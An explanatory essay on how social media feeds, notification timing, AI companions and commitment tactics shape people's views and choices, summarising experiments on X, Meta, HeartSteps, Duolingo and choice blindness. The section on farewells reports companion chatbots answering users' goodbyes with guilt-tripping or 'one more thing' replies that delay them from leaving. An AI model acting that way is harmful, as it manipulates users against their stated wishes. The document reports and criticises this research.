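In these experiments, researchers chose which results participants saw. On a real platform, people's reactions also affect what they see next. Someone who reads a few angry posts about immigration may come to care more about the issue, follow people who write about it, and so see more posts on the subject. Communication researchers call this a *reinforcing spiral*, in which people select media that suit their views and those media strengthen the views.

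A recommender can speed up both halves of the spiral, much as in the preference amplification models from Facebook's researchers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop as a major hypothesis for how feeds polarise people. In a spiral, though, the person's own decisions, such as which accounts to follow, also matter, and they can outlast the algorithm that prompted them.

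A spiral doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose a change in the feed makes Ruth's interest in national politics rise by an amount d. Her new interest changes what she sees, which raises her interest again by a fraction g of the first rise, and so on:

total change = d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g), if g is less than 1

If g is 0.2, the spiral adds a quarter to the original effect, and if g is 0.5, it doubles the effect. Her interest keeps growing only if g is 1 or more, and even then something else eventually stops it, such as boredom or a shortage of new scandals. The size of g depends on how much her interest changes what she sees and how much that changes her interest in turn. If either effect is weak, the spiral is weak, so evidence that feeds follow people's interests isn't enough to show that they polarise anyone.

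### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence on both links is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some of them, and added posts from other accounts. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through a polling company, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people.

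Because 76% of participants already used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, the study contained two experiments. It tested the effects of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and off for algorithmic users.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
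| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on shifted political opinions 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points in a conservative direction. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with or on *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the other party). The results suggest that opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and little among Democrats.

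None of the effects of switching the algorithm off differed reliably from zero. This part of the study had about three times as many participants as the other part, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result.

To see what the algorithm selected, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 2.9 percentage points more conservative posts and 1.0 point more liberal ones. It also contained more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, whose share was 11.3% rather than 26.7%. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average.

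People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept following mostly the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why the two halves of the experiment had different results. The algorithm introduces people to new accounts, and once they follow those accounts, the accounts' posts also appear in their chronological feeds. Among the smaller group who ran the extension at the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never switched.

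This also makes it harder to use a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. If Ruth followed a dozen politics accounts because the algorithm suggested them, a chronological feed would keep showing her politics and little of the local paper, even though the algorithm no longer ranked her feed.

The published averages also fit this explanation. After seven weeks, 40.9% of the people who had switched the algorithm on held a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of long-standing users who had kept it on. On Republican priorities, the figures were 42.5% and 43.3%. If algorithmic feeds had earlier moved the long-standing users in the same way, the new users caught up with them within seven weeks, which would suggest a spiral that levels off fairly soon.

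But the two groups may have differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so chronological users had deliberately switched away from it. They were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but acknowledge that they could not rule out less visible ones. For example, someone who wants control over her feed might also react more strongly when she loses it. Random assignment provides convincing evidence of how switching the algorithm on affected people who had chosen the chronological feed, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would have had the same effect on everyone else.

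The experiment also didn't follow anyone who switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that the algorithm's effects persist comes from comparing two different sets of users and from the finding about followed accounts. The effects could also depend on the period, since X can change its algorithm at any time and the study took place about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump.

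### The null results at Meta and YouTube

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, they moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

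A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. A third removed reshared posts. None of these changes altered political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess, one of the researchers.

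Studies of YouTube's recommendations and Google's search results reached similar conclusions. According to Gauthier and colleagues, they found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of what they already agree with. One of the YouTube studies used automated accounts, or bots, to estimate the recommender's effect. Researchers can control exactly what bots watch, which helps them find out what an algorithm shows. Bots have no opinions, however, so such a study can test whether the recommender narrows what people see but not whether the videos change their minds.

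### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower change than replacing the whole feed. The researchers moved only posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they scrolled.

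A language model scored each political post on eight features, including partisan hostility, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with normal feeds, participants spent a week in one of two experiments. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the study removed nothing from the feeds.

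Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to the 2024 version of the paper, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes, which sounds dramatic partly because attitudes change by only about 0.7 degrees a year. The uncertainty is also large, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

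Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the change in feelings about the other party lasted longer. Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers detected no change in how often people visited the site, reposted or liked posts. A company might therefore be able to reduce hostile posts without losing much engagement.

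### Why the results differ

If feeds influence people mainly by getting them to follow new accounts, switching the algorithm off should do little, because people keep the accounts. That would explain why switching to a chronological feed had little effect in Meta's experiment, where participants had already been using algorithmic feeds. Quitting a platform should have more effect, because people then lose the accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite some evidence for this. People who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, and a similar experiment in 2020 found fewer net votes for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

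Followed accounts can't explain everything. Nyhan and colleagues reduced what users saw from like-minded sources, including ones they already knew, and people's attitudes still didn't change. Perhaps by 2020 those attitudes no longer depended on seeing more like-minded content. Or perhaps agreeing with a source matters less than what it posts, since a relative who votes the same way may rarely post about politics.

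Differences in content also help explain why re-ranking worked. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Facebook users with a chronological feed, for example, saw more untrustworthy content but fewer insults. Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked only the posts they expected to polarise people, then asked about the feelings those posts were most likely to affect.

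Results also depend on which attitudes researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party identity and hostility to the other party are harder to change in a few weeks than opinions about current events. This fits the X experiment, where views of Zelensky changed but partisanship didn't. But in the re-ranking study, feelings about the other party changed within a week. These feelings may respond to a large change in the number of hostile posts but hardly at all to a few extra conservative posts.

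The platform and the year could account for some of the remaining differences. X is unusually political, and Meta's experiments took place during a presidential campaign, when people heard about politics from many other sources.

Self-selection among X's chronological users is still the hardest explanation to rule out. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning new users to the algorithmic or chronological feed before they had followed anyone, then switching the algorithm off for half of those who got it. If that half kept both the accounts they had followed and the opinions they had formed under the algorithm, its early selection would have had a lasting effect. If they kept the accounts but their opinions returned toward what they had been, followed accounts would not be enough to explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little.

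## How much does the timing of a message matter?

A feed or a search page can only influence people who are looking at it. A notification reaches people who are doing something else, so the sender has to choose a moment. A notification from Ruth's politics site gets her attention at 10:40 p.m. because she is usually in bed with her phone by then. The same headline at 1 p.m. would probably have no effect.

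The effect of timing is harder to estimate because most experiments compare a message with no message, or one message with another. Very few send the same message at different times.

### How a system picks a moment

The clearest descriptions of message timing come from health research. A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* is a programme, usually a phone app, that tries to support people when they need help and can use it. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* explains the parts using a study of people trying to stop smoking. At each *decision point*, which comes every two hours while the person is awake, the app considers a *tailoring variable*, such as the person's reported stress. A *decision rule* then determines whether the app offers an easy coping exercise, a more demanding one or no prompt.

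A person can need help at a time when they are unable or unwilling to act on it. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* describes a chatbot for older adults with cognitive decline that first looked for an opportunity to help, which the researchers call *vulnerability*. It then checked *receptivity* by asking whether the person felt able and willing to do an activity later that day. It suggested an activity, such as a half-hour walk, only if the person said yes, and in the evening it asked whether they had done it.

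Such questions interrupt people too, so researchers also try to estimate receptivity without asking. *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App* describes a planned trial that collects sensor data to train models to predict, in real time, when someone is likely to respond.

Commercial systems have similar decision points. According to *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), LinkedIn drops notifications that people are unlikely to click, queues the less urgent ones, and reconsiders every four hours whether to send them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) gives a colleague's work anniversary as an example of news that can wait until the site expects it to help long-term engagement most. A health app is supposed to send messages when a person needs help and would accept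 it, but a company that earns money from visits has a reason to care mainly about whether the person will respond.

### Send now or wait

Suppose Ruth's local paper can send her one notification a day. A simple estimate of what a message is worth at a given hour is

net value = (p₁ − p₀) − c(1 − p₁)

Here p₁ is the chance that she visits if the paper sends the message, p₀ is the chance that she would have visited anyway, and c is the number of future visits the paper loses, on average, when a message brings no visit. It loses them because she gets used to ignoring its messages or switches them off. With invented figures and c set at 0.1, her day looks like this:

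| Time | Visits anyway | Visits if messaged | Gain | Cost of annoyance | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m., breakfast | 50% | 52% | 0.02 | 0.048 | −0.028 |
| 1 p.m., at work | 2% | 6% | 0.04 | 0.094 | −0.054 |
| 6 p.m., cooking | 5% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.080 | +0.070 |
| 9 p.m., on the sofa | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.060 | +0.240 |

The message is worth sending at six or nine, but not at one, and the newspaper does better to wait until nine. Ruth is most likely to visit at breakfast, but a message sent then adds almost nothing to that likelihood. A newspaper that judged its notifications by how many visits followed them would therefore send them all at breakfast.

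If the system ignores the future, c is zero and every hour looks worth a message. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at Twitter, now X. A system that counts only immediate opens will always send, because a notification can't be opened unless it is sent. Companies usually add rules of thumb to limit sending, such as a daily cap or a minimum predicted chance of an open.

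O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace Twitter's rule with a model of habituation. They counted how many notifications in a row each person had opened or ignored, and found that people who had just ignored several were less likely to open the next. The notifications may not have caused all of this pattern, since someone with a busy week will ignore every notification until it ends. The researchers therefore tested several assumptions about how much the notifications had caused. The test ran for 33 days, and the changes below are relative to the old rule.

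| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, same daily limit | +17% | −12% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, limit raised by two | +25% | −16% | +0.50% |
| Habituation model, 20% assumed causal, limit raised by two | −6% | +8% | +0.20% |
| Habituation model, 40% assumed causal, same limit | −13% | +14% | −0.34% |

The first habituation policy did better than the old rule on every measure in the table, but the second lost daily users. Sending every notification brought in the most daily users, so a company that judged the test by that measure alone would have chosen to send more, even though people ignored more of what they got. The researchers detected no change in how many people switched notifications off, which people rarely do. Either the harm from annoying people takes longer than a month to appear, or it is smaller than the designers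 feared.

### Randomising moments instead of people

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each person at every decision point, whereas an ordinary trial randomises them only once, to get an app or not. The repeated randomisation lets researchers compare moments when the app sent something with similar moments when it did not.

The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. For six weeks, 44 adults could receive suggestions at five times a day that they had chosen themselves. Each time, the app decided at random whether to suggest a walk, suggest a break from sitting, or send nothing. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* adds that it sent nothing if its sensors showed that the person was already walking. That gives up to 9,240 decisions (44 × 42 × 5), so a small group of people can yield a fairly precise estimate. The outcome was the number of steps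 in the next 30 minutes:

effect = average steps after a suggestion − average steps after no suggestion

Averaged over the study, a suggestion to walk or to break up sitting added 35 steps to a base of 253, or 14%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps.

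These averages cover an effect that declined steeply over the weeks. At the start of the study, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, about three minutes' walk, which more than doubled what people would otherwise have done. HeartSteps also provides less evidence about timing than its design suggests, because participants had picked the five times themselves. The trial shows that a message at a convenient moment works better than no message, but not how much worse an inconvenient moment would have been.

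Trials of whole programmes also leave the benefit of timing in doubt. According to the review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, these programmes look fairly effective compared with usual care or no treatment. Two trials with heart patients found gains of 489 and 1,327 steps a day. Compared with an app that only counts steps, the extra benefit was smaller or even negative. Some of the apparent benefit of good timing may therefore come from having an app at all, although the heart patients may also have had more reason to walk. A second review, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, calls the evidence in chronic disease preliminary because the trials are few, small and short.

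### Changing only the hour

A trial in India comes much closer to isolating timing. Kilkari, a government programme, makes weekly recorded health calls to millions of pregnant women and new mothers, normally at random hours. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm choose among seven time slots for about 6,500 women, while a similar group kept the random hours. The algorithm was a *bandit*, which tries different options and gradually favours those that work. Its design also assumed that women's habits follow a few common patterns, so it could use data from similar women to choose each woman's slot.

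Over two weeks, women answered 46.3% of the calls that the algorithm timed and 44.8% of the others. The algorithm's group was already half a percentage point ahead before the change, so the true gain may be closer to one point than 1.5. In a programme this large, even one point means many more answered calls, but the effect is small for a system that learned each woman's habits. Answering the phone is also very different from acting on the advice.

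Timing sometimes matters a great deal because of platform rules rather than psychology. WhatsApp lets an organisation write freely to someone only within 24 hours of that person's last message. After that, it delivers only templates approved in advance. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) studied a Nigerian chatbot for mothers that did not follow this rule. Its offer to connect mothers with a medical professional reached 0.3% of those whose 24 hours had run out. The researchers estimate that an approved template would have reached more than 80%. In their simulations, reinforcement learning also arrived at the simple rule of switching to a template after 24 hours, and never outperformed it.

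Duolingo's published algorithm for its language-practice reminders chooses which message to send, not what time of day to send it. The company's *Hi its Duo the AI behind the meme* explains that engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days, then built a bandit algorithm that is rewarded when someone completes a lesson. They found that a reminder works best when the learner has never seen it. An ordinary bandit would find the best message and repeat it until it stopped working, so the engineers made theirs hold back any reminder the learner had seen recently, which means the timing that matters here is the gap between repeats. Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, report that the algorithm raised daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%.

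Other companies report gains of a similar size. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that improved the choice of videos in notifications and raised daily users by 0.181%. ByteDance's scheduler for Douyin, which chooses when to send notifications, raised active days by 0.28%. For someone who opens the app 300 days a year, that is less than one extra day. Improved notifications seem to have a very small effect on the average user, though a minority could respond much more strongly.

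### When someone says goodbye

All these systems have to predict when a person will be receptive. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, often don't have to predict when a user is about to leave, because the user says so. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections of chatbot conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

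The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond. A language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. Because a program sent the goodbyes, real customers may get such replies more or less often. The test also doesn't show whether anyone designed the replies or whether the models learned them from fiction and role-play.

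De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Would stop using the app |
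|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times, is so large because people who got a neutral farewell hardly wrote anything more. The strongest reply made people stay about six times as long, an extra 82 seconds.

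Enjoyment explained none of the increase in people staying. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led some people to write back to the pushier replies. Many others wrote back to be polite. Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. The tactic is a clear case of timing against someone's interest as she sees it, because she has said she wants to leave and the reply works by delaying her.

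In a third experiment, "one more thing" worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations, so it doesn't seem to need an emotional bond. These replies worked when people were leaving, but nobody tested the same sentences in the middle of a conversation, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from timing. They also covered single sessions with paid participants, so they don't show whether keeping someone a minute longer makes them more likely to return the next day.

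### Advertising to teenagers in distress

An AI system could also use a person's low mood as a signal to sell them something. Internal Facebook documents reported in 2017 are good evidence that people at the company had considered detecting when teenagers felt insecure. They are weaker evidence that Facebook targeted advertisements based on those feelings, which it denied.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, went further in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and had shared this with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said her testimony was false. An insider's account deserves some weight, but records of which advertisements teenagers saw, and when, would be much better evidence than her word or the company's.

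A denial could also be accurate and still miss part of the problem. Suppose a system learns that girls who have just deleted a photo of themselves are more likely to tap on make-up ads. It can start showing them these ads at that moment even if no advertiser asked for insecure teenagers and nothing in its data is labelled as insecurity. Rules against exploiting vulnerability may have trouble with a case like this because nobody decided to target vulnerable people.

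The same hour can suit opposite purposes. In *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020) explain that they moved a daily message from 11 a.m. to the evening because people may be more at risk of drinking too much then, and freer to use the app. A beer company would also have good reason to send its messages in the evening.

### Assistants that speak first

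Most chat assistants wait for a question. A *proactive* assistant can start the conversation, for instance by mentioning a delivery or suggesting a cheaper train. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked decisions that such an assistant makes at each opportunity: whether to speak, and, if so, what to say and how much to do without asking. People who get badly timed help tend to lose trust in the assistant and switch these features off. The researchers trained an assistant on the simulated weeks of 1,000 invented people, then adapted it to each real user with simple feedback. The study's 34 participants reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted, but their satisfaction doesn't show that the timing served them well.

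*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured timing separately from content. Eighty-nine people held group chats about research or travel plans, then wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have added, such as the price of a hotel. For each message, group members marked the ideal point to add it and the range of points they would have accepted. The researchers then asked 15 AI models to place the same messages.

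When the models could see the whole conversation, they chose a point that at least one group member considered ideal for the message 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide live, one turn at a time, they did so 19.0% of the time, and 46.4% of their placements came before anyone in the group would have accepted the message. People who had not taken part in the chats did slightly better on the live task, at 23.7%. Part of the difficulty is that group members all agreed on the ideal point for only 30% of messages.

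In their written reasoning, the models justified speaking only by the message's relevance about 93% of the time, and they almost never considered waiting for a better moment. This resembles the short-sighted notification system, which sends whatever has some chance of being opened. So for now, assistants seem more likely to interrupt clumsily than to pick the perfect moment to influence someone. Giving advice early has a separate effect, because the advice may arrive before people have formed their own view.

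### Hard to see, easy to tire of

If most of the politics site's notifications reached Ruth on nights after she had slept badly, she could still read every one and find nothing wrong, because each would be a true headline sent at a plausible hour. To notice the pattern, she would have to compare when they arrived with how she had slept, and she never sees when the system held a message back.

An outside auditor has the same difficulty. The auditor can see from a collection of messages what the company sent, but also needs to know when it sent them, what it had recorded about the person at the time, and when it chose to wait. Companies don't always keep a record of when they chose to wait. O'Brien and colleagues had no record of when Twitter decided not to send a notification, which made it harder to work out what the notifications caused.

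Judging messages one at a time can also miss effects that build up. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and rate AI-written exercise prompts for those moments. Basing a prompt on the person's personality scores made no detectable difference to its rating. But people who saw a larger share of personality-based prompts rated the prompts as more personal and appropriate overall. This is only an association, based on messages people imagined receiving, and those who saw more personality-based prompts may have differed in other ways. Still, it shows how an audit of single messages could miss a difference that appears when people are compared.

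However, people get tired of messages. HeartSteps lost most of its early effect within six weeks, and Duolingo's reminders become less effective when repeated. Habituation probably limits a fixed message more than a system that can switch between messages and space out repeats, as Duolingo's does. Annoyance is also easy to underestimate, because annoyed people drop out of the data. In the Nigerian study, mothers who got more messages were no more likely to opt out, but the records covered only mothers who were still in contact with the service.

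Annoyance protects people best from messages they recognise as pushy. In the companion experiments, the needy and aggressive replies made people want to abandon the app. The "One more thing" reply did not, although it held people longest and readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that dropped the replies its users complained about would keep this one.

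## What happens when people commit before they have deliberated?

It took Ruth very little effort to pick a "main source" and name the phone she was leaning towards, but both early answers can affect what she chooses later. This is partly because the systems base their next suggestions on those answers, and partly because people who have made a small choice sometimes go on to act, and even feel, as if they had meant it. Psychologists were studying the second effect decades before feeds and chat assistants existed.

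### Small requests and rising prices

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list all their household products. Of the women who had not been contacted before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap on the phone three days earlier. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, but 76% did when the researchers had first asked them to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Psychologists call the tactic of making a small request before a larger one *foot-in-the-door*.

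Later results are weaker. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2003 experiment by Burger and Caldwell in which people were asked to spend a Saturday afternoon sorting donated food. About 51% agreed if they had just signed a petition about homelessness, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. The usual explanation is that signing makes people see themselves as someone who helps. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original study in two countries. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either. The average effect across studies tends to be small, and no later study has found an effect as large as the first one did.

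*Low-balling* means getting someone to agree to a request and then making the terms worse. In 1978 Robert Cialdini and colleagues invited students to take part in an experiment that began at seven in the morning. 24% of students turned up when they were told the time at the start, compared with 53% when they were told only after saying yes. Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 comparisons and found that 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball and 32.6% when they heard the full terms first. They searched only published articles, so the true difference may be smaller.

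The tactic seems to stop working when the cost rises a lot. One study asked people to give $2 to a cancer charity, and 26.3% of those asked for the full amount from the start gave it. The share was 40.5% among people who had first agreed to give $1.50, but only 10.8% among those who had first agreed to 50 cents. A shopping assistant could therefore probably add a delivery charge to Ruth's phone with less risk of losing the sale than if it doubled the price.

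Burger and Caputo give three possible explanations for low-balling. People may feel committed to the action or to the person who asked, or they may not want to look insincere. In two experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person made the second request, which suggests that the relationship matters. If so, an early yes should influence people less on a checkout page than with a salesman. A chat assistant may fall somewhere in between, since many people who kept replying to a clingy AI companion did so to be polite.

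All of these experiments measured what people agreed to do, which can differ from what they prefer. Someone who turns up at seven in the morning because she promised to may still hate getting up early.

### Liking what one has chosen

Since 1956 psychologists have tested whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate items such as albums, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. The best-known explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people reduce by deciding that it wasn't so good.

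Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out in 2010 that this experiment can produce the same pattern when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating are seldom liked equally. Suppose Ruth's settled liking for one album is 7.4 out of 10 and for another is 6.6, but on the first day she happens to give both a 7. If she picks the first album, her next ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6. The gap between the two has grown by 0.8 points, although she likes both exactly as much as before. Even if she picks the album she really prefers only three times in four, the average result is still positive:

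average spread = 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4

In a free-choice experiment, a participant's choice of album revealed which one she already preferred, and the researchers mistook this for an effect of choosing. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and got the pattern that dissonance theory predicts, including a larger spread after difficult choices than after easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of this problem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be saved. The practical objection doesn't depend on the proof, because experiments have since measured the false effect directly.

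One solution is to have some people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. The later choice can't have caused any spread between those two ratings, so researchers can subtract it from the spread found in the usual order, where the choice comes between the ratings. Another solution is to make the choice uninformative about existing preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, when the screen had shown only nonsense letters. People still rated the destination they thought they had chosen more highly afterwards. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, this didn't happen when people believed a computer had made the choice.

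Izuma and Murayama combined four sets of results that addressed the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 reported in an earlier review of the field. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. They found no sign that selective publication explained the result. Choosing therefore probably does change preferences, but by less than psychologists believed for fifty years.

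The effect of choosing on later preferences may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested it using lotteries with real payouts. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was obviously worse or obviously better, which let the researchers randomly assign people to choose or reject the target without deceiving them. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, eight times with different pairs. On average, the 586 people in the main analysis picked the target 6.05 times out of eight if they had earlier chosen it and 6.02 times if they had rejected it.

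That null result is clear, but it applies to a narrow kind of choice. The first choices involved no trade-off and so no regret, and the screen showed every probability and payout. Ruth's choice of a main news source is closer to the holiday experiment, because she has only a vague idea of what she is choosing between. There is also little evidence that the effect lasts. One study retested people three years later, but Izuma and Murayama note that it did not report a significant difference at that point between them and the group that made its choices last.

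### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Many people gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

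It also happens with politics. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) surveyed voters during a Swedish general election on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers then used sleight of hand to change the answers so that each voter seemed to support the other side. Voters noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), false feedback about people's own answers led to lasting changes in their views. This is the strongest evidence that people can come to hold an opinion because they believe they already held it.

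But the strength of this effect seems to depend on the place and the question. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar study in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish researchers, found no change in how people intended to vote. People were also less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, so they seem to have kept some trace of their original opinion. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but it claims only that this happened "at least momentarily".

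*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested people who rate AI answers for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped. Many developers train chat assistants on such ratings, in which a person picks the better of two answers. The researchers swapped the chosen answer 200 times across 50 people, and the raters missed 91% of the swaps. The paper compares this with 87% for faces and 67% for moral attitudes. Some raters who reported nothing odd still gave reasons that fitted their original pick, which resembles the loss of confidence in Argentina. The texts were unfamiliar and the raters had no stake in them, so many may not have cared which answer won. This is still a problem for developers, because the training treats each pick as a preference.

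An ordinary assistant could accidentally cause a mild form of choice blindness. If Ruth only mentioned some blurred photographs in a long conversation, but the assistant writes in its summary that she "prefers a phone with a good camera", she may accept the summary and start giving reasons for that preference.

### Advice before and after a first judgement

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant which phone to buy, and it recommends one with a good camera. If she had already decided on a phone that is easy to repair, she would notice the disagreement and might ask the assistant to explain it. If she hadn't decided, she would have nothing to compare the advice with, and nobody could find out what she would have chosen without it. The advice may also steer her thinking, because she is likely to start with the features it mentions. When people see a predicted star rating for a programme, they rate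 it closer to that prediction, even if they have just watched it. Advice probably has at least as much effect on someone who has not yet formed a view.

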